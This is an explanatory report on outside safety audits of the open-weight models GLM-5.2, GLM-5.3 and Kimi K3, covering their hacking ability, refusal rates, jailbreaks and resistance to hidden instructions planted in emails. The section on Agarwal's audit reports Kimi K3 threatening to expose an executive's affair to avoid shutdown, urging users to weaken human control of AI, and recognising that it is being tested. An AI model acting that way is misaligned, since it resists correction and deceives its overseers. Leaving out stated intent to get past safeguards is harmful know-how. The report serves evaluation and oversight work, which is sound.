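If a model's ability θᵢ equals a task's difficulty δⱼ, the model has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so raising ability by a fixed amount always multiplies the odds by the same factor. CAISI scales its charts so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A model with a 50% chance on a task would have a 76% chance if it were 200 points more able, and 91% if it were 400 points more able.

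The method can compare models that did not all take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap. CAISI fitted the overall scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks and made a separate scale for cyber tasks. It estimated DeepSeek's score of 32 on the hacking puzzles the same way.

CAISI chose the simplest version of the method, which gives each model one ability score and each task one difficulty score. CAISI says this version predicts results well. But it assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, so it can't represent a model that is unusually good at short tasks and unusually bad at long ones. Two models with the same ability score may therefore fail at different things, and other testers found such a difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

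### Short hacking tasks and long ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 tasks that each test a specific skill. They fall into four levels of difficulty, from 18 tasks that need some technical background but little security knowledge to eight that typically need at least ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months earlier.

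In the second kind of test, a model attacks a simulated network from start to finish. UK AISI estimates that its main example, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. UK AISI also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. The networks have no active defenders, so real targets could be harder.

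UK AISI estimates from these two comparisons that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This gap is the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities may be available without the same safeguards. UK AISI cautions that future open models may not match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

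GLM-5.2 is also cheaper than Opus 4.6. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI put the cost at $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. At those costs, an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GLM-5.2. UK AISI based the figures on advertised prices and notes that its real computing costs may have differed.

The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and found a sharper divide between short and long tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model did best on self-contained technical tasks and solved three that required several linked steps and a change of approach when the first attempt failed. It solved nothing in a second suite, of multi-stage attacks, though it often completed the early stages. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on that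 suite. GLM-5.2 also solved nothing in a third suite, which involves open-ended research on real targets.

Irregular still places the model in a similar range to those three overall, but with lower reliability. Its published summary doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts, so readers can't judge how surprising zero solutions would be. But the pattern agrees with UK AISI's, which came from different tests.

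Better software around the model might close part of the gap. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports 84.8% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about known software vulnerabilities, for a system of several specialised agents that all run on GLM-5.2. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.2, as Jessie reports it, is 77.2, so Tencent's system may have added more than seven points, though both companies scored their own products and their settings may differ. Replacing the older GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 raised the system's score by less than a point, from 84.0%. Auditors who use a simple harness, as CAISI did for most of its agent tests, probably measure less than a well-equipped attacker could achieve. UK AISI says its own results likely slightly underestimate the open models because it did not tune its setup to them.

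Earlier tests had made GLM-5.2 look stronger. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it on par with leading American models on benchmarks for investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability is only an early part of an attack, so a model could do well on these benchmarks and still struggle to complete an attack.

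### Why one tester saw refusals and another saw none

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of the tasks. CAISI found that the model refused most of the malicious cyber requests in CAISI's own test. The two findings mostly cover different requests, so they conflict less than they seem to.

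CAISI's test had 30 single-message requests on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking techniques also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. With that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still complied with only a small share of requests. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker might learn little from them.

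CAISI also gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each, a model gets a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The tasks include no mention of a victim or criminal purpose. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

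GLM-5.2 seems to react much more to the intent a user states than to the skill it is asked to supply. A request to break into a company's network and destroy its records makes the user's intent clear, while a request to demonstrate a flaw in a supplied program could come from a student, a professional tester or a criminal. CAISI similarly concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when nothing in the request is openly malicious. An attacker can take advantage of this by leaving out the purpose of the request.

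SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to the ten exploit tasks than to the 30 malicious requests. The Next Web describes the cyber part as a benchmark, and capability benchmarks usually present hacking as a technical exercise. UK AISI's experience fits this explanation, since safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, mostly when asked to take programs apart to see how they work, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

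The host is a second possible cause. CAISI tested the bare weights, while a company that offers a model through a public interface can add its own filters. If SaferAI tested through such an interface, as many outside testers do, any filters could have added refusals but not removed those trained into the model. That SaferAI found no refusals would then suggest that the host had no filter that flagged these tasks as harmful. A host can also change the system prompt or numerical precision, and either could affect how readily a model refuses. To separate these effects, someone would have to send SaferAI's tasks to CAISI's copy of the model and CAISI's 30 requests to the public service.

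The samples are also small. A model that refused one exploit task in five would still have about an 11% chance of completing ten without a refusal. All ten tasks involve the same software, so they show little about how the model treats other kinds of attack. If GLM-5.2 had refused 24 of the 30 requests, for example, its true refusal rate on such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%.

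The two testers' biology results conflict less than they first appear to. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models, so it did refuse some. SaferAI used dual-use tasks, which a model may treat as ordinary science. CAISI does not say how many questions it asked or describe them beyond calling them sensitive.

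CAISI's biology test also measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. A fluent but wrong answer therefore counts as compliance, even though it would be of little use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer compares its model with GLM-5.2 and eleven other open models, scores refusals separately from correctness on several biology tests. One weakness is that three of the compared models, including GLM-5.2, also grade the answers on some of those tests.

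According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's cyber tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark on it. This is good evidence that Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2 behave differently. But SaferAI therefore had no complete cyber score for Opus 4.7, so the article's claim that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind that model on cyber tasks needs other evidence. CAISI and UK AISI provide some, because they compared GLM-5.2 with other Claude models that completed their tests.

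### Attacks on the user's own agent

Refusals are meant to stop a user from doing harm, while agent security is meant to protect the user. For example, if an email contains hidden instructions to forward private files, an agent reading it for the user should ignore those instructions. Such attacks are called agent hijacking.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents, and planted instructions for four malicious tasks in them. For each model and each combination of task and material, it chose the best of 31 public attacks on one set of examples and then measured that attack on another set, as a real attacker might prepare in advance. None of the chosen attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

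CAISI then used software that generates new attacks and adapts them to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered one malicious task in one kind of material, with five runs, so it can't support a precise ranking. CAISI therefore concludes only that GLM-5.2 is probably more robust than other open-weight models.

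Z.ai had published no results on hijacking, and it could have used these results to advertise the model. When a developer reports nothing, an outside audit may find good results as well as bad ones.

### How far the objections reach

CAISI keeps its tests on hijacking, malicious cyber requests and sensitive biology private, so nobody outside CAISI can rerun them. PortBench, the test behind its dispute with Z.ai over coding, is also private. CAISI has good reasons to withhold the questions, which could be hazardous or end up in models' training data. But it could still publish the number of biology questions, the instructions to its judge models, and how often those models agree with people.

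Several of CAISI's capability results are easier to check. ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and GPQA are public, and anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run them on it. CAISI also describes its budgets, harness and host in enough detail for others to make a serious attempt at reproducing the results. UK AISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions about the model's cyber ability in their own tests. Their agreement is reassuring, though CAISI and UK AISI have a working relationship and later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together.

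A second objection is that CAISI, an American government body, is judging a Chinese company. CAISI is independent of Z.ai, since it does not work for the company and needed no permission from it, but the American government has an interest in how the two countries' AI compares. CAISI's main charts show American and Chinese progress as separate lines, and its report includes details of Z.ai's revenue and stock-market listing that have no bearing on safety.

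According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive. This timing made the comparison more delicate, because a finding that the Chinese model was unsafe would have suited the US government.

National interest could affect an audit even if no one falsifies a score, because an agency chooses which models to examine, which risks to measure and what to compare them with. For example, when CAISI compared safeguards, it tested the American models with their public filters on and GLM-5.2 with no filters, because someone who runs the weights at home would have none. The comparison fairly reflects what users of each product encounter, but it does not show that Z.ai's training was less effective at teaching refusal than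 OpenAI's or Anthropic's, since some of the American refusals may have come from filters. CAISI had unfiltered versions of some of the American models for its capability tests, and running the refusal tests on those as well would have helped to separate the effects of training from those of filters.

On the other hand, CAISI made several choices that helped Z.ai. It used the developer's recommended settings and the prompt that raised the model's mathematics scores. It also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world at release, and that it resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese models. An agency that only wanted to discredit Z.ai would have had little reason to report this. Other organisations also found that the model helps with hacking tasks. UK AISI's support is weaker evidence against national bias than SaferAI's, because UK AISI belongs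 to an allied government. A Chinese institute that repeated the public tests would provide stronger evidence than either, but it could not check the safeguard results without CAISI's private questions. National interest is therefore hardest to rule out in the safeguard results, which matter most for safety.

The third objection is that refusal rates mean little for a model whose weights anyone can change. Users can remove refusals by further training, or by abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal behind refusals. CAISI acknowledges this and presents its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, but it did not test a modified version. Readers would learn more about a determined attacker from a test of how much time and money it takes to remove the refusals, and how much ability the model loses as a result, than from another set of prompts.

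Refusal rates still matter for people who use the model as it comes, including customers of hosting companies that add no filters. They also show what the least skilled attacker can get with no effort. The objection hardly applies to hijacking, because the person running an agent wants it to resist hidden instructions and has no reason to remove that resistance. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, organisations that run the model themselves also take on access controls, logging and monitoring. They can use CAISI's results to see where they most need those protections.

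A low refusal rate can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models, after guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that this was overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. His example, as The Next Web describes it, was that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The refusal rates don't show whether attackers or defenders will make better use of the model.

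### A slower release for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, 2026, four weeks after CAISI released its assessment, and this time the company raised the danger itself. Axios reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, and would meanwhile give access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen.

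Z.ai also published cyber scores for GLM-5.3, which it had not done when it released GLM-5.2. Jessie reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's 24.4. There were two official CyberGym scores, 83.5 in Z.ai's Chinese documentation and 84.5 elsewhere. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as attributing every gain to post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training, since both models have the same base. According to Axios, Z.ai had let the model practise security tasks, so its cyber ability was at least partly deliberate.

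The outside tests of GLM-5.2 may have influenced these decisions, but the new scores could explain them just as well. In a passage that TraeAI reproduces, Z.ai said that the new model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks" and called for a staged release. The model's score on an exploit test had just doubled, which would have been a reason for caution even if nobody had audited GLM-5.2.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks of testing with its partners. The partners' head start was short compared with the 4 to 7 months by which UK AISI found open models trailing closed ones. The screening and monitoring systems protect only the copies that someone runs with them. Axios noted that Z.ai had acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model after release.

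CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities on September 17, and Anthropic published its own on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and argues for restricted releases like its own, so an outside replication would be useful. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so other testers can attempt one without asking for access to the model.

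## Kimi K3: a one-person audit with public logs

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It published the weights on July 27 under a custom licence that, according to TechInformed, lets other companies host the model. The Future of Life Institute did not grade Moonshot in its index, so outside tests of K3 had more to cover. Two appeared within a month of the release. British and American government testers measured how well K3 can hack, and Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research examined how it behaves.

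### The British and American hacking test

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and published their assessment on July 23, four days before the weights came out. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models.

The agencies tested K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for the stages of an attack, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's own code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 earned all its credit from the earlier stages and never ran its own code, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. CAISI had published a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 six days earlier, and the agencies do not explain the difference, so the size of K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is uncertain.

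The agencies also had K3 attack the 32-step simulated network that UK AISI used for GLM-5.2. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The one success shows that K3 can complete the attack, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The agencies conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. Real networks may be harder, partly because the builders of this one deliberately put a route through it.

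The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, as in CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

### The audit of K3's behaviour

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) looked at behaviour that the government test left out, such as deception, manipulation and refusals. The audit is self-published and dated August 10. Agarwal ran the tests, checked some of the grading by hand and wrote the conclusions himself, and he names no outside reviewer. He published his logs, judge prompts and settings, but some of the logs a reader would need are missing.

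Agarwal tested K3 in two configurations. One ran on Moonshot's own servers, with Moonshot's filter active and reasoning on, so the model wrote out its thinking before answering. The other used the official weights on the servers of a hosting company, Together, with no filter and reasoning off. Running K3 himself would have been difficult because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each.

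He also tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for comparison. Every test was a single message, with no tools and the provider's default settings. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers.

| Test | K3 at Moonshot (reasoning, filter) | K3 at Together (neither) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% | 13% | 0% | 98% |
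| Honesty score (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.508 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% | not given | not given | not given |

The blackmail scenario comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Lynch and colleagues. The model works as a company's email agent and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test records whether the model threatens to reveal the affair. Agarwal ran the scenario 100 times in each configuration. At Together, the blackmail rate was 22% or 26%, depending on which of two graders he used. K3 did nothing harmful in two related scenarios, one about leaking secrets and one about letting a person die.

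The honesty test, MASK, has 1,000 items and gives the model a reason to say something false. The persuasion test has 600 items and records whether the model tries to talk a user into something objectionable, such as weakening human control of AI. On another group of topics, which almost everyone would consider harmful, K3 attempted persuasion 58% of the time when hosted by Together and never when hosted by Moonshot.

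K3's ranking among the models therefore depends on the configuration. Run through Moonshot, it blackmailed less often than GPT-4o and was more honest than Claude, but through Together it blackmailed more often than GPT-4o and was slightly less honest. The Moonshot results are the fairer comparison because Agarwal also ran the other models with their providers' default settings and filters.

Other results were less dramatic. On StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreak attempts where lower scores are better, K3 scored 0.048, close to GPT-4o's 0.053 and DeepSeek's 0.032, while Claude scored 0.203. K3 answered 88.9% of questions correctly on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for DeepSeek.

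### Blank answers that looked like refusals

One of the tests Agarwal ran, XSTest, mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, with unsafe ones. A model should answer the harmless prompts and refuse the unsafe ones. At Moonshot, K3 appeared to refuse 70% of the harmless prompts and 98% of the unsafe ones. Taken at face value, those figures would mean that K3 was too cautious to be of much use.

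But most of the harmless prompts had received an empty answer. Agarwal concluded that Moonshot's filter had blocked them and that the 70% measured the filter. At Together, K3 refused only 4.0% of the harmless prompts and 86.5% of the unsafe ones. The audit's revision history lists "filter-free corrections" after the initial version.

The same problem can make a model's score understate what it knows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% on the biology questions, about the same as guessing among four options, because its provider blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions and the scoring counted each blocked question as wrong. Claude scored 65.1% on the rest. That figure still isn't comparable with K3's 88.9%, because the questions that weren't blocked may be easier or harder than the others.

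Agarwal is probably right that a filter caused most of the blanks at Moonshot, where 93.1% of the biology questions got no answer. But a model that reasons before it answers can also return nothing because it used up its whole length limit on reasoning. Hosts usually send a code with each response to indicate why it ended, and an auditor should record that code and count blanks separately from refusals.

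Blank answers made K3 look worse on the harmless prompts, but they could make it look better in the blackmail, honesty and persuasion tests, because a blank answer contains no blackmail, lies or persuasion. Agarwal doesn't report how many answers in those tests were blank. For blackmail, there is some evidence against a large effect. He read 100 transcripts by hand, apparently those from the Moonshot blackmail runs, and found a statement about being tested in every one, so none can have been completely empty. The filter could still have removed a final answer and left the reasoning.

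### The runs that are missing

The audit's main weakness is that the host, the reasoning setting and the filter all changed between the two configurations. Any of them, alone or in combination, could have raised the blackmail rate from 4% to more than 20%. Agarwal warns that both the filter and the reasoning setting may have reduced the misbehaviour he saw at Moonshot. But in his discussion he attributes the changes in honesty and blackmail to reasoning alone, a conclusion the design can't support.

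Four more runs of each test would go a long way towards separating the causes:

| Host | Reasoning | Filter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | On | On | Done |
| Moonshot | Off | On | Missing |
| Moonshot | On | Off | Missing, and only Moonshot could allow it |
| Together | On | None | Missing |
| Together | Off | None | Done |
| Another outside host | On | None | Missing |

The most useful additional test would be to run K3 at Together with reasoning on, because only the reasoning setting would differ from the existing Together run. If the blackmail rate fell to around 4%, reasoning would explain most of the gap. If it stayed above 20%, the cause would have to be Moonshot's filter or another part of its hosting. A run at Moonshot with reasoning off, if the service allows it, would show whether reasoning has the same effect when a filter is in place.

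Separating the filter's effect from the host's is harder because an outsider cannot switch off Moonshot's filter. An auditor could partly separate the two by excluding every prompt that came back blank from Moonshot from both hosts' results and comparing the rest. This would not account for a filter that rewrites answers or adds hidden instructions. Running K3 on another outside host would show how much results vary between hosts without filters.

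All the runs should use the same prompts, judge, temperature and length limit. They also need more attempts. With 100 in each configuration, the difference between 4% and 22% is clearly more than chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 27 points. If reasoning accounts for half of the gap, so that switching it off raises the blackmail rate from 13% to 22%, an auditor would need roughly 280 attempts per run to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

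The audit shows that K3's results can vary widely with the configuration, and Agarwal is right to report a range instead of a single score. His conclusion about risk is less convincing. He argues that K3's remaining danger comes more from the spread of dangerous knowledge and from later fine-tuning than from obvious misbehaviour by the model as Moonshot released it. But when he tested the official weights at Together, K3 tried to talk users into undermining human control 95% of the time, and he ran no fine-tuning tests.

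### K3's statements that it was being tested

Agarwal counted evaluation awareness only when the model explicitly said that the scenario was a test of it, and the judges had to quote the statement. In the Moonshot runs, GPT-5.4 found such a statement in 93% of transcripts and Claude in 73%, and both found one in 69%. Agarwal found one in every transcript. He thinks the judges missed some because they read only the first 6,000 characters. Many of K3's statements were specific. Of the 100 transcripts, 42 used the phrase "agentic misalignment" and 53 named Anthropic, where the tests originated.

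He answered "yes" every time, so his check shows that the judges miss some real statements but can't show how often they report one that isn't there. To measure that, he would have needed transcripts without any such statement, and ideally a second human reader.

In the transcripts from Together, K3 said it was being tested 91% of the time in the blackmail scenario, 98% in the one about letting someone die and 36% in the one about leaking secrets. The last figure doesn't quite fit Agarwal's description of awareness as "near-universal". Claude said it was being tested in 61% of its transcripts, DeepSeek in 1% and GPT-4o in none. Because a model may recognise a test without saying so, GPT-4o's zero doesn't show that it was unaware.

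Agarwal concludes that awareness of being tested is neither a warning sign nor a guarantee of good behaviour. In the Together runs, K3 resorted to blackmail in about a quarter of the blackmail scenario's runs, although it nearly always stated that it was in a test. It leaked nothing in the leak scenario, although it mentioned a test in only about a third of those runs. But K3 might have more reason to misbehave in one scenario than in the other. It would be better to compare runs in which K3 mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't, within the same scenario, but K3 didn't mention a test in only nine of Together's 100 blackmail runs, which is too few for a useful comparison.

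A low blackmail rate is weak evidence about how a model would behave in a real office if the model can name the test it is taking. A new scenario that K3 is unlikely to have seen in training would give stronger evidence.

### Four days to reply

Agarwal sent his findings to Moonshot on August 6 and published them four days later. This practice, known as a right of reply, lets the subject of a report respond but not block its publication. He promised to add Moonshot's response word for word, and the published audit lists it as pending.

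Four days is a short time for a company to examine thousands of test results, especially in a foreign language. Moonshot was best placed to explain the blank answers, since it knows what its filter blocks, so the short notice made it more likely that an error of this kind would reach readers uncorrected.

But a longer wait doesn't guarantee an answer. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, emailed Moonshot on July 27 about a jailbreak that worked on two Kimi models, and wrote again about a week later. It published on September 12, nearly seven weeks after its first email. Mindgard says that Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the BBC's story. Moonshot told the BBC that it values outside contributions, and shared part of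 an email to Mindgard saying that its model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests.

In software security, researchers usually keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days so that the maker can fix it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that AI has no equivalent. Freedom to Tinker reported him saying that it is often unclear whom to notify, because a flaw in a model can also affect every company that builds on it. Agarwal's audit gives attackers no new technique, so it needed a 90-day wait less than Mindgard's jailbreak did. Moonshot also could not have repaired the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded. Its reply would mainly have made the audit more accurate, and a week or two might have been enough for that.

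### The revoked key and the case for safe harbours

Agarwal's audit of a Chinese model also depended on OpenAI, whose models he used for comparison and as a judge. On August 8, OpenAI revoked his access key, citing "prohibitive biological use". He had used the key to send WMDP-bio questions and answers on August 6 and to judge more biology answers earlier on August 8. By his account, OpenAI cut him off within about an hour and a half of his last successful request.

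He searched his logs and found no answers that OpenAI had refused or cut short because of the flag, so the revocation doesn't seem to have distorted the results. An earlier revocation could have ended the audit. OpenAI's account of the revocation is not public. It is reasonable for a system that scans traffic for dangerous biology to flag a long series of questions on the subject, but an auditor measuring a model's dangerous knowledge sends much the same traffic as someone trying to acquire it.

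Two years earlier, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had proposed a remedy called a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. They found that the major companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work that outside testers do, including jailbreaking. They also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect anonymity. Much of their evidence came from informal conversations with people who do this work, and they acknowledged that this left out anyone the rules had already scared away.

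Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, this would mainly cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns unauthorised access to computers, and a section of copyright law on bypassing technical locks. It would not protect researchers from criminal charges. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that the company not be the sole judge of good faith.

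Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. One way is to let universities or nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their keys. Another is an appeals process like the one Longpre and colleagues sketch, in which researchers register their project, key, timeline and sensitive topics in advance. When the company's systems flag an account, staff check whether the traffic matches the registered plan. A researcher who still loses access can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

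Such a system might have saved Agarwal's key, since a registration form could have listed the biology test and its dates. But the sketch also includes a check on whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. A one-person auditor might fail that check, even though people without an institution have the fewest ways to complain.

### What companies have adopted

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the new wording's scope was still somewhat unclear. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the argument to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress encourages protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. As of February 2025, no major developer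 offered comprehensive protection for outside testers, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Adopters promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service (HackerOne, 2026). They also promise to support a researcher if someone else sues. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes.

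The standard is closer to a legal safe harbour than to a technical one. An exemption from the terms of service might help a researcher argue against a suspension, but the announcement describes no appeals process. HackerOne also limits the protection to research on the adopting company's own systems. If OpenAI had adopted the standard, Agarwal could have argued that his tests of GPT-4o qualified, but it would have been harder to argue that using an OpenAI model to grade K3's answers did.

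Companies have been more willing to pay for reports of flaws than to give up control over who may look for them. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a public programme that accepts reports of safety problems even when they aren't security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the programme covers risks from agents, such as data theft through hidden instructions. OpenAI's biology programme is more restricted. Applicants must submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

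Anthropic's main programme covers faults in its infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, a condition that Longpre and colleagues had objected to in 2024. It runs a separate programme for model safety, but researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta for covering catastrophic risks in its programmes.

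These programmes can find serious flaws, but they are a poor fit for an audit like Agarwal's. He was comparing several companies' models and wanted to publish every log, which a non-disclosure agreement could prevent.

### Whether misusers could claim the same protection

Someone trying to make a weapon could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that safe harbour protection depends on a person's conduct, not their identity, and that reviewers or a court would examine that conduct afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose the protection, so companies could still act against misuse and would still have a duty to prevent it.

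This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour. A lawsuit comes after the event, so there is time to look at the evidence. Also, few people planning an attack would be stopped by the company's terms of service but go ahead because of a research exemption.

It works less well for the technical safe harbour. Suspending an account can stop someone before they obtain dangerous instructions, which a later finding of bad faith cannot take back. Registration and approval by an institution reduce this risk, but an impostor might pass both checks, and a real researcher's key could be stolen. Longpre and colleagues concede that the objections need fuller treatment and that the trade-offs need more evidence.

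A company could limit the danger by protecting the researcher's account without approving every request. For instance, it could keep the account working but block the riskiest biology prompts while a person reviews them. Public tests such as WMDP-bio are easier to handle because their questions are already online, so a company can recognise them. Someone who sends all 1,273 in order is probably running a benchmark.

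## How to reproduce an audit from its code, prompts and logs

Agarwal published logs, judge prompts and settings from his audit of Kimi K3 so that others could check it at three levels. Rescoring means grading the stored answers again without querying Kimi K3 again. Rerunning means using the same code to collect new answers. Reimplementing means rebuilding the test from its written description and running it.

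| Depth | Errors it can expose | Errors it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | A lenient or erratic judge, blank answers counted as refusals, arithmetic mistakes | A faulty prompt, a lucky sample, runs that the auditor left out |
| Rerunning | Results that depended on luck, or on a host or default setting that has since changed | A bug in the shared code, a test that measures the wrong thing |
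| Reimplementing | Bugs in the original code, choices missing from the description | Flaws in the test's design, which both versions share |

Rescoring takes the least work, and it is enough to find mistakes such as the blank answers that made K3 seem to refuse 70% of harmless prompts. Reimplementing takes the most work, but if independently written code gives the same score, a bug in either version is unlikely to explain the result. A mismatch is hard to interpret. CAISI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench gave GLM-5.2 a lower score than Z.ai reported, and it is impossible to tell from the two scores alone whether either setup was at fault.

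### The procedure, step by step

Agarwal ran all his tests in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. He took his blackmail scenario from *Agentic Misalignment*, the study for which Lynch and colleagues released their code. A reviewer who wants to repeat his work, or an auditor who wants others to be able to, would take these steps:

1. Fix the version of the code and the dataset. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, a guide to a public collection of tests for Inspect, gives an example. GPT-4o earned a medal in 31.8% of a set of machine-learning competitions under version 4-B of the test, and in 18.2% under version 3-A, which allowed less time per attempt. Inspect Evals attributes the lower scores to the time limit, but the standard errors of 9.9 and 8.2 points are large enough for chance to explain the gap. The reviewer should also note the version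 of Inspect, because UK AISI keeps fixing it. One fix concerned damaged logs that the software had read as empty. For the blackmail scenario she needs the exact variant too, since Lynch and colleagues varied the model's goal and whether the company planned to replace it.

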